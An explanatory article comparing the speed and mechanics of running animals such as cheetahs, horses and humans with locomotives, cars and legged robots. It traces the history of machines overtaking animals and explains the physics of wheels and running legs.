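# Wheeled and legged machines compared with running animals

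## What is compared: animals, machines and kinds of ground

Land locomotion is the movement of an animal or machine over the ground under its own power. Most large land animals use legs for it, and most machines use wheels. Machines have been faster on rails and roads for more than a century. Locomotives outran the horse in the nineteenth century, and a car reached the cheetah's speed in 1899. Away from roads, animals were ahead, and engineers spent decades on walking machines that could not cross a stony hillside as well as a goat. In 2026, humanoid robots (two-legged machines of roughly human shape) ran 100 metres and a half marathon faster than any human, but on natural ground robots still do not match the agility (the ability to change speed and direction quickly) of animals.

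Moving over land sounds like a single activity, yet machines are far ahead of animals in some respects and far behind in others. Any explanation has to start with how fast animals run, over what distance and on what surface, and the published figures are less reliable than they appear in record books.

### Peak speed and sustained speed

Peak speed is the highest speed a runner reaches at any moment. Sustained speed is the average over a stated distance or time. Usain Bolt's 100-metre world record of 9.58 seconds is an average of 10.4 metres per second (m/s), including the start from rest. Wilson, Lowe and colleagues (2013), in *Locomotion dynamics of hunting in wild cheetahs*, use about 12 m/s as the human racing speed, from an analysis of the same race. Comparing one runner's peak speed with another's average therefore favours the first by about 15 per cent.

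The gap is wider for cheetahs. Guinness World Records' *Fastest mammal on land* describes a 1999 race in Cape Town in which a young cheetah went from rest to 50 mph (80 km/h) in 3.6 seconds. It ran the full 100 metres in 6.19 seconds, an average of only 16.2 m/s, which a good racehorse can hold for more than two kilometres. The cheetah cannot compete over longer distances. The pronghorn, a North American animal resembling an antelope, has kept up 56 km/h for 6.6 km. Hildebrand (1959), in *Motions of the Running Cheetah and Horse*, repeats an older report that two mongrel dogs brought a cheetah to bay after about four kilometres.

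Most of the evidence for horses and people comes from race times, which give average speeds over a measured course. Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed for a racehorse* lists the Thoroughbred Winning Brew, who ran a quarter of a mile (402 metres) in 20.57 seconds in 2008. That entry is out of date. Horse Racing Sense's *The Fastest Racehorses Ever* gives a Thoroughbred time of 19.93 seconds from 2020 and a time of 20.274 seconds for a quarter horse, a breed named for this distance. The two times differ by less than two per cent, which is less than the difference a standing or moving start can make. Popular accounts credit the quarter horse with 88 km/h, but a race average of 71 km/h neither confirms nor rules out a peak that high.

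Among human distance runners, Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won the 2026 London Marathon in 1:59:30 (London Marathon Events, *Kenya's Sabastian Sawe smashes two-hour barrier to make sporting history*, 2026). His time is now the official world record, according to Marathon Handbook's *It's Official*. In August 2026 Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia ran a half marathon in 56:51.

### How fast is a cheetah?

The best-known timing dates from 1965, when Craig Sharp, a British athletics coach visiting Kenya, timed a tame female cheetah with a stopwatch. Times Higher Education describes a 220-yard (201-metre) course with an 18-metre run-up, a Land Rover trailing meat, and strands of wool across the start and finish for the cheetah to break. The ground was firm and level under a little dust, and the three runs took 7.0, 6.9 and 7.2 seconds, according to Pictures of Cats' *Cheetah Speed*, which summarises Sharp's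 own paper. The mean of those times gives 28.6 m/s, or 103 km/h. Published figures range from 102.5 to 105 km/h, mostly because of rounding. An error of 0.2 seconds on a hand-held watch would change the result by about 3 km/h. This is a sustained speed over a short distance from a moving start, so the cheetah's peak speed was presumably a little higher.

Wilson and colleagues fitted five wild cheetahs in Botswana with collars that combined satellite positioning with sensors for acceleration and rotation. Over 17 months, they recorded 367 runs, most of them hunts. The highest speed, averaged over one stride, was 25.9 m/s (93 km/h). The other four cheetahs peaked at between 20.1 and 25.4 m/s. The average top speed across all runs was much lower, at 14.9 m/s, and the cheetahs usually held their top speed for only one or two seconds. The mean distance of a run was 173 metres.

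The difference between 103 and 93 km/h cannot be attributed to running in the bush alone, because the animals and methods also differed. Sharp's cheetah was sprinting flat out behind a lure, while a wild cheetah runs only as fast as the hunt requires. Wilson and colleagues suggest that cheetahs chasing gazelle on open savannah may run faster than the ones they studied. Captive cheetahs do not always reach high speeds either, and few studies have recorded them running faster than a racing greyhound.

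| Runner | Kind of speed | m/s | km/h | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, tame | Sustained, 201 m, moving start | 28.6 | 103 | Stopwatch, mean of three runs (Pictures of Cats) |
| Cheetah, wild | Peak, best of 367 runs | 25.9 | 93 | Collar, averaged over a stride (Wilson and colleagues) |
| Cheetah, wild | Peak, mean of 367 runs | 14.9 | 54 | Collar (Wilson and colleagues) |
| Thoroughbred | Sustained, 402 m | 20.2 | 73 | Race time (Horse Racing Sense) |
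| Quarter horse | Sustained, 402 m | 19.8 | 71 | Race time (Horse Racing Sense) |
| Thoroughbred | Sustained, 2,414 m | 16.9 | 61 | Race time (Guinness World Records) |
| Greyhound | Racing speed | 18 | 65 | Published racing data (Wilson and colleagues) |
| Human sprinter | Peak in 100 m | 12 | 43 | Analysis of Bolt's record (Wilson and colleagues) |
| Human sprinter | Sustained, 100 m | 10.4 | 38 | Race time, 9.58 s |
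| Human distance runner | Sustained, half marathon | 6.2 | 22 | Race time, 56:51 |
| Human distance runner | Sustained, marathon | 5.9 | 21 | Race time, 1:59:30 (London Marathon Events) |

Many readers will have seen a higher speed given for the cheetah. The Physics Factbook's *Speed of a Cheetah* collects examples from reference books, including a 1998 almanac that gives 70 mph (113 km/h). The figure of 70 or 71 mph comes from at least two sources, and neither is reliable.

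A 1957 magazine-style article by a writer named Severin reported that a captive cheetah at Ocala, Florida, had covered an 80-yard course from a crouch in 2.25 seconds, an average of 71 mph. Hildebrand, a zoologist at the University of California, rejected the claim two years later. The enclosure was only about 65 yards long, the timing was inexact and the average was miscalculated (80 yards in 2.25 seconds is nearly 73 mph). He then went to Florida, laid chalk lines across the track every five yards and filmed the same cat at 200 frames a second. Hildebrand (1961), *Further Studies on Locomotion of the Cheetah*, reports speeds of 28 to 38 mph (45 to 60 km/h) over nine runs. He thought the cat was by no means running its hardest.

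The other source is a 1954 book by Bourlière, which reports that a cheetah ran more than 700 yards (640 metres) in 20 seconds. In a passage from his 1982 book on cheetahs, reproduced on the enthusiasts' website The CheetahSpot, Randall Eaton doubts this report because he had seldom seen a cheetah run at top speed for more than 200 or 300 yards. The collar data support his doubt, since the longest of the 367 runs was 559 metres and peak speed lasted a second or two. Eaton did accept the Florida figure as accurately clocked, apparently on Severin's word, 23 years after Hildebrand had criticised it in detail.

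A cheetah may still be able to reach 70 mph. Hildebrand recorded a general consensus that it could. Hunter (2020), in *The Cheetah's Speed Limit*, calls the maximum an open question and finds it easy to imagine cheetahs exceeding 110 km/h on the East African grasslands. But Sharp's timing remains the highest measurement, so about 29 m/s (104 km/h) is the figure to use. A few more kilometres per hour would hardly affect a comparison with cars.

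### Gait and balance

A gait is the repeating order in which the feet touch and leave the ground. A person changes gait by going from a walk, in which at least one foot is always on the ground, to a run, in which both feet are briefly in the air. Four legs allow more gaits. The Florida cheetah walked at about 5 km/h, trotted at 20 and galloped above that. A galloping horse normally has all four feet off the ground once in each stride, and a cheetah does so at least twice.

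Speed is stride length divided by stride time, and Hildebrand's films indicate that a cheetah speeds up mainly by lengthening its stride. Between roughly 53 and 90 km/h, stride length grew from about 4.4 to 7 metres, while stride time fell only from 0.31 to 0.28 seconds. Ground contact took up 68 per cent of each stride at the lower speed and 54 per cent at the higher speed.

Legs have to hold the body up as well as drive it forward, and they can keep it balanced in two ways. In static stability, the centre of mass always stays above the area enclosed by the supporting feet. A toddler who crawls upstairs, moving one hand or knee at a time, is close to this, because she can stop at any point without falling. Dynamic stability depends on continued movement. A person who is running has it, and would fall if frozen in mid-stride. The Florida cheetah liked to finish a run by turning sharply round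 a tree, and on those turns it leaned so far that the line from its back to its belly was only 29 degrees from the ground. At that angle, it would fall on its side unless its next foot landed in time and in the right place.

Wheels make much of the work of balancing unnecessary, since a parked car stays upright with nobody in it. Hildebrand considered an old remark that a wheel would do the job of a galloping horse's front legs better. He estimated that a horse galloping at 40 mph loses only about 0.03 mph by raising its forequarters over stiff forelegs. He added that a wheel would also need to bank and shift sideways to keep its load balanced.

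### Prepared ground and rough ground

Prepared ground is a surface that people have made or cleared for travel, such as a rail, a road, a running track, a treadmill or a supermarket floor. Rough ground is natural or broken terrain, with steps, gaps, slopes, loose material or vegetation. A person can push a loaded trolley across a supermarket floor with one finger, but on rough ground such as a pebble beach the trolley stops within a metre, while a dog can trot across without slowing down.

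The race figures in the table all come from prepared ground. Sharp's strip in Kenya is a borderline case, because it was natural soil but firm, level and carefully measured. Only the collar data describe animals on ground that nobody had chosen. About half the Botswana runs took place in open grassland, 28 per cent in open shrub or around large trees, and 24 per cent in dense vegetation, yet speed and distance differed little between them. The cheetahs made a kill on 31 per cent of runs in dense cover and 20 per cent in the open, a difference just short of statistical significance. A wild cheetah in an older Disney documentary also ran fast among shrubs 15 to 60 centimetres high. Hildebrand put its speed at about 90 km/h after the cameraman corrected the frame rate. That estimate is rough because it rests on an assumed body length, but it is close to the best collar reading.

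Top speed is also a poor summary of what these animals do. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a cheetah at 25.9 m/s would need a turning circle 52 metres in radius and six seconds to reverse direction. That is too wide and slow to follow a dodging impala, so the cheetah brakes. Slowing from 16 to 4 m/s takes three strides and about a second, and cuts the radius of its tightest possible turn from nearly 20 metres to 1.2. The hardest turns required sideways grip greater than the animal's own weight, which the cheetah gets from ridged pads and from claws that work like the studs on a football boot. *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey*, a second study with data loggers on free-ranging cats, found the same pattern of a sprint to close the distance, followed by a slower phase of sharp turns that began five to eight seconds before the end of the chase.

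### Better at what?

Whether a car or a goat is better at moving over land depends on the ground. A car can carry four people and their luggage along a motorway at 110 km/h for several hundred kilometres, but it may not get past the first rock in a boulder field that a goat can hop across. Averaging the two results would not help anyone planning a journey.

The question can be answered only when speed, load, distance and ground are all specified, because changing any one of them can change the ranking. The cheetah beats the horse over 200 metres but loses over two kilometres, even with the same ground and load. The goat's win on the boulders assumes that it carries no load. The car and the goat have different capability profiles, meaning that they are strong and weak at different tasks. A traveller with 80 kilograms of baggage and a mountain path to follow would do better with a mule than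 with either.

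## How locomotives and cars passed the horse and the cheetah

In 1800 nobody could travel over land faster than a galloping horse, as Museum Wales notes in its account of the first railway locomotive. A century later, trains regularly ran at up to 60 mph (97 km/h). It is harder to say when machines became faster than animals, because many of the early speeds repeated in books come from builders, passengers or newspapers, and only some were timed over a measured distance.

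### From walking pace to 30 miles an hour

In 1769, Nicolas Cugnot, a French military engineer, built the first vehicle able to move without animal power. Its boiler fed steam alternately to two cylinders on either side of a single drive wheel, and ratchets converted the pistons' push into rotation. Google Arts & Culture says his second wagon carried five tons at 4 km/h, slower than most people walk. It gives no distance or time, so the speed is an unverified claim. Cugnot abandoned the project in 1771.

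Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, ran the first steam locomotive on rails in south Wales on 21 February 1804. It pulled ten tons of iron, five wagons and 70 men along a track built for horse-drawn wagons. Grace's Guide's *Richard Trevithick* gives a distance of 9.75 miles, a time of four hours and five minutes, and an average speed of nearly 5 mph. The correct average is 2.4 mph (3.8 km/h). The error seems to come from a letter by Trevithick, which Preserved British Steam Locomotives' *Richard Trevithick 1804 Penydarren* quotes. He wrote that the engine went nearly five miles an hour "while working", which leaves out the stops. The stops must have been long, because the journey would take less than two hours at 5 mph. In the version of the letter on Spartacus Educational, he mentions large rocks that his party had to clear.

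The first careful speed test came 25 years later at Rainhill, near Liverpool, where the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for the best locomotive. *Rainhill Trials*, on Grace's Guide, reproduces the rules. Each engine had to pull three times its own weight for 35 miles, back and forth on a short level track. It had to average at least 10 mph over 30 of those miles, with the rest allowed for starting and stopping, and the judges timed every trip. Only the Rocket, built by George and Robert Stephenson, finished.

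Sources give two different sets of times for the Rocket. The Spectator's *Locomotive Carriages* (December 1829) gives 3 hours 10 minutes and 2 hours 52 minutes, including all stops, for two journeys of 35 miles, or 11 and 12 mph. Dionysius Lardner's history of the steam engine, available on Scriptorium, gives about 2 hours 14 minutes and 2 hours 7 minutes for 30 miles, or 13.4 and 14.2 mph. The two accounts are compatible if Lardner counted only the full-speed part of each trip.

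Lardner put the Rocket's top speed at just above 29 mph. Without its load, the engine covered seven miles in 14 minutes 14 seconds, an average of 29.5 mph (47 km/h). This is the best-supported high speed from the trials. The Spectator's *Trial of Steam Carriages* repeats a Liverpool newspaper's "almost incredible" figure of 32 mph but gives no time or distance. The lighter Novelty supposedly pulled nine tons at 30 to 32 mph, but its boiler joints then gave way after two passes of the course in the formal test.

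A locomotive had now certainly outrun a horse in harness, but not a racehorse. The Spectator reckoned that a horse uses all its strength to move its own body at 12 mph and can pull nothing beyond that speed. Thoroughbreds average 61 km/h over a mile and a half, so a good one galloping beside the track at Rainhill would have easily beaten the Rocket over that distance.

The best-known race between a locomotive and a horse is said to have taken place in Maryland in August 1830. Peter Cooper had built a small engine, later named Tom Thumb, to persuade the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad that steam could replace its horses. B&O Railroad Museum's *Tom Thumb* gives the engine's speed as 10 to 14 mph and treats the race as a legend that no document has confirmed. The detailed story comes from John Latrobe, a passenger, whose 1868 recollections are reprinted in Minnesota State's *First American Steam Railroad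 (1830)*. In his account, a grey horse pulling a railway car on the parallel track took the lead while the engine was building up steam. The engine caught and passed it, but then the belt that drove the engine's blower slipped off, the fire died down, and the horse won. Latrobe put the engine's top speed at 18 mph. Even if he remembered correctly after 38 years, neither the engine nor the horse came near the speed of a free gallop.

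### Express trains pass both animals

By the 1840s British railway companies were arguing about gauge, the distance between the rails. Most lines used 4 feet 8½ inches, while the Great Western Railway used 7 feet and claimed that this allowed higher speeds. In July 1845 the government appointed commissioners to settle the matter, and they supervised trials on both gauges.

A *Morning Herald* reporter summarised the results in June 1846, in an article reprinted as Great Western Star's *Speed and Power of the Locomotive* (2021). Pulling 50 tons, the best narrow-gauge engine reached 56 or 57 mph and averaged about 48 mph (77 km/h). Professor Airy, one of the commissioners, declined to ride on it a second time because the motion seemed so dangerous. The engine's average speed was higher than the 73 km/h a Thoroughbred has managed over a quarter of a mile, so locomotives had passed the racehorse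 by the spring of 1846 at the latest. They had perhaps done so years earlier, since the reporter added that older broad-gauge engines had gone even faster.

On 13 June 1846 the Great Western Railway's new engine, also called Great Western, hauled 100 tons from London towards Bristol. It covered 116 miles in 142 minutes, including nine minutes of stops. A reporter gave its maximum speed as 70 mph (113 km/h), about 10 km/h faster than the tame cheetah Craig Sharp timed in 1965. The journey time is credible because anyone with a watch could check it against the mileposts. The momentary maximum is harder to establish, and the reporter plainly favoured the broad gauge. Other figures for the same month are higher but no better supported. Grace's Guide's *Locomotive* reports a statement that the engine ran 77.25 miles to Swindon in 78 minutes, and Preserved British Steam Locomotives' *Iron Duke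 4-2-2 GWR (Broad Gauge)* gives a top speed of 74½ mph.

Later testimony makes such a speed more credible. In an 1888 letter to *The Times*, preserved in the newspaper archive Papers Past, a traveller recalled repeatedly timing Great Western expresses at 48 seconds a mile, or 75 mph. He also reported that a train ran the 53 miles from Paddington to Didcot in 47 minutes in May 1848. If he was right, the train averaged 68 mph (109 km/h) over 85 kilometres, from a standing start to a full stop, which is faster than Sharp's cheetah ran over 201 metres. An article in NZETC, a New Zealand text archive, gives the scheduled time as 57 minutes and the usual time of fast runs as 47 or 48, but it also relies on *The Times*, so the two accounts may not be independent. The same article cites a speed of 72 mph in 1856 from the records of Charles Rous-Marten, a respected timer of trains.

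A machine probably first exceeded the cheetah's top speed in 1846, though 1856 is a safer date because it does not depend on the *Morning Herald*.

### Cars catch up in five months

Cars reached these speeds half a century after trains, but their speeds are much better documented. On 18 December 1898 Count Gaston de Chasseloup-Laubat set the first recognised land speed record, driving an electric car made by Jeantaud over a measured kilometre at Achères, near Paris, at 63.15 km/h. This was well below the speed of an 1840s express train. Camille Jenatzy, a Belgian driver, reached 66.66 km/h on 17 January 1899, lost the record the same day and regained it on 27 January with 80.35 km/h, which was faster than the Thoroughbred's quarter-mile average.

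Chasseloup-Laubat replied with a roughly streamlined car. Jenatzy then built a torpedo-shaped electric vehicle called La Jamais Contente ("the never satisfied"), and on 29 April 1899 (some accounts give 1 May) it averaged 105.88 km/h. This was less than 3 km/h faster than Sharp's cheetah, a difference within the possible error of Sharp's stopwatch. But Jenatzy held his speed for a kilometre, farther than any of the collared cheetahs in Botswana ran. If cheetahs can reach 70 mph (113 km/h), as many books state, cars did not pass them until 1902, when Léon Serpollet drove a steam car at about 120 km/h in Nice.

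The first runs at 100 mph (161 km/h) followed quickly. Experimental electric railcars near Berlin exceeded 200 km/h in October 1903, and in July 1904 Louis Rigolly drove a petrol car at 166.6 km/h at Ostend. It is less certain when a steam locomotive first reached 100 mph. In May 1904 Rous-Marten, riding behind the locomotive City of Truro, timed a quarter of a mile at 8.8 seconds, which gives 102.3 mph. A time of 9.0 seconds would have given exactly 100 mph, and railway historians still disagree about whether the engine reached that speed. Flying Scotsman's run in 1934 is usually considered the first authenticated 100 mph by a steam locomotive.

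Today's machines are far faster than any animal. A modified French high-speed train, the V150, reached 574.8 km/h in 2007, more than five times the speed of Sharp's cheetah. Andy Green set the current land speed record of 1,228 km/h in October 1997, driving the British jet car ThrustSSC. Under rules introduced after Jenatzy's record, that figure is the average of two runs in opposite directions within an hour, which largely cancels out the effects of wind and slope.

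| Date | Machine | km/h | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769–1771 | Cugnot's second wagon | 4 | Claim (Google Arts & Culture) |
| 1804 | Trevithick's locomotive, loaded | 3.8 | Builder's time for the whole journey (Grace's Guide) |
| 1829 | Rocket, loaded | 22–23 | Times at a judged trial (Scriptorium) |
| 1829 | Rocket, no load | 47 | Time over seven miles (The Spectator) |
| 1830 | Tom Thumb, peak | 29 | Passenger's memory, 38 years later (Minnesota State) |
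| 1846 | Great Western, average with stops | 79 | Reporter's time over 116 miles (Great Western Star) |
| 1846 | Great Western, peak | 113 | Newspaper claim (Great Western Star) |
| 1848 | Great Western express, average | 109 | Letter written 40 years later (Papers Past) |
| 1898 | Jeantaud electric car | 63 | Timed kilometre |
| 1899 | La Jamais Contente | 106 | Timed kilometre |
| 1904 | City of Truro, peak | 165 | One observer's stopwatch, disputed |
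| 1997 | ThrustSSC | 1,228 | Certified average of two runs |
| 2007 | V150 train, peak | 575 | Instrumented test run |

### What raised the speed

An early locomotive could go only as fast as its boiler could make steam. Pulling a train twice as fast against the same resistance takes twice the power, and each turn of the wheels uses another charge of steam. Science Museum Group's *Stephenson's Rocket* names two devices that the Stephensons combined to make steam faster. The first was a boiler with many tubes, which carried hot gases through the water and heated it over a much larger surface. The second was the blast-pipe, which sent used steam up the chimney and drew air through the fire, so the draught grew stronger as the engine worked harder. Trevithick had already turned his exhaust into the chimney in 1804. Cooper relied on a belt-driven blower instead, and if Latrobe's story is true,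 he lost the race because of it.

Higher steam pressure and larger boilers and wheels also made locomotives faster. The Rainhill rules set steam pressure at 50 pounds per square inch. In 1846, Great Western worked at 100, with 278 boiler tubes and about 160 square metres of heating surface. Its driving wheels were eight feet across, so each turn carried the engine 7.7 metres, and at 70 mph they turned only about four times a second. Wheels half that diameter would have had to turn about eight times a second, with the pistons moving back and forth twice as often.

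Locomotives also needed track that could bear their weight. Trevithick's locomotive weighed about five tons according to Guinness World Records' *First steam locomotive to run on rails*, or seven according to Spartacus Educational, and it ran on short cast-iron plates meant for horse-drawn wagons. It broke plates on all three of its journeys, and the ironworks' owner then gave up on the idea. The Great Western Railway's London to Bristol line, by contrast, had gentle slopes and as few curves as its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, could manage.

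Even so, the expresses of the 1840s ran nearly as fast as their track could bear. The gauge commissioners' report, printed in The Spectator's *Uniformity of Gauge*, lists six accidents between October 1840 and May 1845 in which trains ran off the line for reasons other than an obstruction or an obvious failure. Seven more happened in the next seven months, and the commissioners blamed them all on excessive speed. In their account, an engine sinks on one side where rain has softened the ground under the rails, springs up again and begins to rock. If it meets a weak rail before the rocking dies down, it comes off the line.

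Cars had to cope with a rougher surface. Air-filled tyres, which La Jamais Contente used, helped because they give way over small bumps and keep their grip where a rigid wheel would bounce. At very high speeds, however, tyres become a problem because the force pulling the tread outwards grows with the square of the speed. The fastest wheel-driven car, Turbinator II, reached 745 km/h in 2018, about seven times Jenatzy's speed, so that force would be about 50 times as great on a wheel of the same size. Grip also limits how hard the tyres can push such a car forward.

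A jet car avoids the second difficulty because its engine pushes it forward by throwing air backwards, and the wheels only carry and steer it. Craig Breedlove's Spirit of America reached 655.7 km/h in September 1963, but the international motoring federation did not accept the record because the vehicle had three wheels and its engine drove none of them. In December 1964 the motoring and motorcycling federations agreed to recognise the highest speed of any vehicle running on wheels, whatever pushed it. No wheel-driven car has held the absolute record since.

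### How many years did it take?

Whether machines overtook the fastest animals within a century of their invention depends mostly on which machine counts as the first. The table uses the Thoroughbred's 73 km/h and Sharp's figure of 103 km/h for the cheetah as the speeds to beat.

| Machine and starting point | Years to pass a racehorse | Years to pass a cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Rail, from Trevithick's locomotive (1804) | 42 at most | 42, or 52 on the safer date |
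| Rail, from Cugnot's wagon (1769) | 77 at most | 77, or 87 on the safer date |
| Car, from Cugnot's wagon (1769) | 130 | 130 |
| Car, from Jeantaud's first electric carriage (1881) | 18 | 18 |

For trains, the claim holds under either starting date. For cars, it fails if the count starts with Cugnot's wagon, which was also a road vehicle. But his design had little to do with the electric cars of 1899, so 1881 is a fairer start for those. Starting with Karl Benz's petrol car of 1886 would shorten the gap to 13 years. Rejecting every railway speed from the 1840s and 1850s and counting from Trevithick to Jenatzy's measured kilometre gives 95 years, still just under a century.

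All the figures in the table compare machines with animals at or near their top speed, but the cheetah loses its advantage over longer distances. In 1829, only 25 years after Trevithick's first run, the Rocket would almost certainly have beaten any cheetah over the seven miles it covered at 47 km/h. A horse would have been harder to beat because it has more stamina.

### Steady progress or sudden jumps

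*Historic trends in land speed records* (2019) examines whether land speed rose gradually or in leaps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological change, based the study on Wikipedia's list of records, which it did not verify. For each record, the group averaged the speeds over one kilometre and one mile. It then drew a straight line through earlier records and expressed any jump above that line in years of progress at the previous rate. A ten-year jump means that a vehicle reached a speed the trend would have predicted ten years later.

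Fitting a single line to the whole history shows no jump of more than ten years' progress. Fitting several straight trends shows four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, all from jet-powered vehicles. The first two came in the mid-1960s, and the last two came from ThrustSSC, which broke the land speed record twice in 1997. The first jet car in the series was on trend.

Arithmetic explains most of the difference. Between 1898 and 1997 the record rose by an average of about 7 mph a year, so a ten-year jump on a single line would have to be about 73 mph. Just before the jets took over, the record was rising by only 1.8 mph a year, so a ten-year jump on that trend takes only 18 mph. A single line therefore hides real changes of pace, but dividing the data into separate trends can make a modest gain look dramatic. The choice of where to divide the data matters a great deal, and a reader who sees only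 the headline result would not know it.

The land speed record clearly rose faster in the 1960s. AI Impacts calculates that it rose by 164 mph a year from the second jet car of 1964 to the end of 1965, about 90 times the earlier rate. Progress then slowed, and the record of 622 mph set in October 1970 stood until 1983.

Cars and trains overtook the animals without jet engines. Cars passed the cheetah within the first five months of the series, 64 years before Spirit of America. Trains, which AI Impacts' data leave out, had probably passed it half a century before the series began.

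## How wheels and legs work: forces, speed limits and energy cost

The locomotives and cars that outran the horse and the cheetah all rolled on wheels. A wheel supports its load without using power and keeps turning in the same direction, whereas a leg uses energy to hold the body up and has to reverse direction twice in every stride. These differences account for much of the gap in speed and energy use between wheeled machines and running animals on prepared ground.

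### One turn of a driven wheel

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on wheels with a radius of 30 cm moves 1.9 metres with each turn of the wheels, so they turn about 16 times a second. The patch of tyre touching the road is stationary for an instant, while the axle moves at 30 m/s and the top of the wheel at 60 m/s. The next patch of tread touches the road before the last one lifts off, so the wheel always carries its share of the car's weight and the axle stays at the same height.

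The engine twists the axle, the tyre pushes backwards on the road, and friction pushes the car forwards. At a steady speed on level ground, this push only has to balance air resistance and rolling resistance. Rolling resistance arises because a tyre flattens against the road and does not return all the energy when it springs back. For an ordinary family car at this speed, the two forces total roughly 500 newtons, about 3 per cent of the car's weight. Two driven wheels can supply that with a torque (twisting force) of 75 newton-metres each.

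A spinning wheel holds a good deal of kinetic energy, but it keeps that energy from one turn to the next, so the engine has to supply it only once. Bearings support the car's weight and need no power when it is parked. Air resistance is the main limit on speed, since doubling the speed takes eight times the power to overcome it. Grip and tyre strength, which troubled the land speed record drivers, also limit speed. This all assumes a hard surface with no steps that are high compared with the wheel.

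### One stride of a running leg

A runner's foot also comes to rest on the ground, but the leg then has to bring it forward again. The foot lands ahead of the hip, and at first the leg slows the body down, bending as it takes the load. Once the hip passes over the foot, the leg straightens and pushes the body up and forwards. At a constant speed, the braking and the forward push cancel out over the stride.

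Once the foot leaves the ground, the leg must stop swinging backwards, swing forwards past the body and slow down again before landing. If the foot spends equal time on the ground and in the air, it must travel forwards through the air at an average of twice the running speed to keep up with the body. In *RAIBO2*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how they allowed for this in a four-legged robot built at KAIST, a South Korean university. For a target speed of 4 m/s, they designed the legs to move the feet at 8 m/s relative to the body, with half of that for the ordinary stride and half in reserve for recovering from disturbances.

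The torque needed to swing a leg through the same arc grows with the square of the stride rate, so reversing the leg becomes much harder as speed rises. In *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) calculated the forces in a four-legged robot running at 10 m/s. The thigh needs about 250 newton-metres to switch from backward to forward swing, two and a half times the peak torque of its motor. The motion of the trunk and the other parts of the legs supplies much of the remaining torque, and the team designed its sprinting robot BP2 to use this.

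The leg also has little time to hold the body up. Averaged over a whole stride, the upward force from the ground must equal the runner's weight at any speed, but a foot can push only while it is down. Suppose a sprinter running at 10 m/s covers one metre while each foot is on the ground, so each contact lasts a tenth of a second. At four steps a second, the feet are down for 40 per cent of the time, so the upward force during contact must average 2.5 times body weight. At 5 m/s, with the same step rate and the same distance covered during each contact, it would have to average only 1.25 times body weight.

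The same calculation applies to a galloping cheetah, although four legs share the load. In Hildebrand's fastest filmed run, the cheetah had at least one foot on the ground for 54 per cent of the stride, so the average force during contact was 1.85 times its weight. In people, this force seems to matter more for speed than how fast the legs swing. Tao and colleagues cite treadmill experiments by Peter Weyand and others, published in 2000, which found that faster sprinters push harder on the ground but do not swing their legs forward any faster.

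Even standing still takes effort if the knees are bent. Hwangbo and colleagues worked out the torque for a 40 kg robot standing on two of its four legs, with lower legs 0.32 metres long and knees bent at a right angle:

40 × 9.81 × 0.32 × cos 45° ÷ 2 ≈ 44 newton-metres at each knee

This is more than half of what each driven wheel needs to keep the 1,500 kg car at motorway speed. An electric motor that holds a knee in place does no mechanical work, but the current still heats its windings. A straighter leg needs less torque, just as a person tires more slowly standing upright than in a crouch.

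### The simplest model of running

A walking person's body rises over a nearly straight leg and then falls forward, much like an upside-down pendulum. It is slowest when it is highest, so it trades speed for height and back again. In running, the body is lowest and slowest midway through each foot's contact with the ground. Labonte, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed*, compare this with a mass bouncing on a spring.

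The spring-loaded inverted pendulum, which Reinhard Blickhan analysed in 1989, is the simplest model of this motion. It treats the body as a single point of mass m and the leg as a spring with no mass, a resting length L₀ and a stiffness k. In the air, only gravity acts. On the ground, with the foot at the origin and the body at position (x, y), the spring has length L = √(x² + y²), and the body accelerates according to two equations:

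m x″ = k(L₀ − L) x/L

m y″ = k(L₀ − L) y/L − mg

The first equation describes both the braking and the push. At landing the body is behind the foot, so x is negative and the spring slows the runner. After the body passes over the foot, x is positive and the spring speeds the runner up. Contact ends when the spring returns to its resting length. The speed, stiffness and angle of the leg at landing then determine the next bounce.

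Leg stiffness also affects how long the foot stays on the ground. For someone hopping gently on the spot, each contact lasts roughly π√(m/k), or half the period of the bounce, where m is body mass and k is leg stiffness. A 70 kg person with a leg stiffness of 11,000 newtons per metre would be on the ground for about a quarter of a second. A stiffer leg would make the contact shorter and harder.

The model is useful because it produces running with so few parts, but it leaves out most of the reasons running uses energy. Its leg weighs nothing, so swinging it forward takes no energy, and its spring returns all the energy it absorbs. Animals come closest to this spring with their tendons, and BP2 has metal springs in its lower legs. In KAIST's Raibo2, the motors imitate a spring by absorbing energy early in the contact and giving it back later. At a trot, the front leg absorbs most of the energy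 and the hind leg does most of the driving.

### Why the fastest runners are of middle size

Mice are slow, and so are elephants. Hirt, Jetz and colleagues (2017), in *A general scaling law reveals why the largest animals are not the fastest*, collected top speeds for 474 species that run, fly or swim, and fitted a curve to each group. For running animals, the curve is

v = 25.5 m^0.26 (1 − e^(−22 m^−0.6))

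where m is the mass in kilograms and v is the speed in kilometres per hour. The first part rises steadily with mass. The part in brackets is close to 1 for small animals and shrinks towards zero for very large ones.

For a 50 kg animal, the first part gives 70.5 km/h and the bracket is 0.88, so the predicted speed is about 62 km/h. For a 500 kg animal, the first part rises to 128 km/h, but the bracket falls to 0.41, so the predicted speed is about 53 km/h. The predicted speed peaks at about 63 km/h for an animal of about 90 kg, and is 27 km/h for a 6,000 kg elephant.

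Hirt and colleagues argue that an animal's top speed is limited by how long it can accelerate. Sprinting uses energy that muscles can release quickly without oxygen, and this supply soon runs out. Larger animals have a bigger supply but take longer to get up to speed. Past a certain size, they use up the supply before they reach the speed their bodies could otherwise manage.

Labonte and colleagues say this type of explanation rests on physical and mathematical errors, and they attribute the speed limits to the muscles themselves. How fast a muscle can shorten limits small animals, and how much work a kilogram of muscle can do in one contraction limits large ones. The two limits are equal at a body mass of about 54 kg. Above that mass, speed would level off, but lifting the body takes up a growing share of the work, so speed falls. At about 15 tonnes, the muscles could do no more than balance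 the animal's weight.

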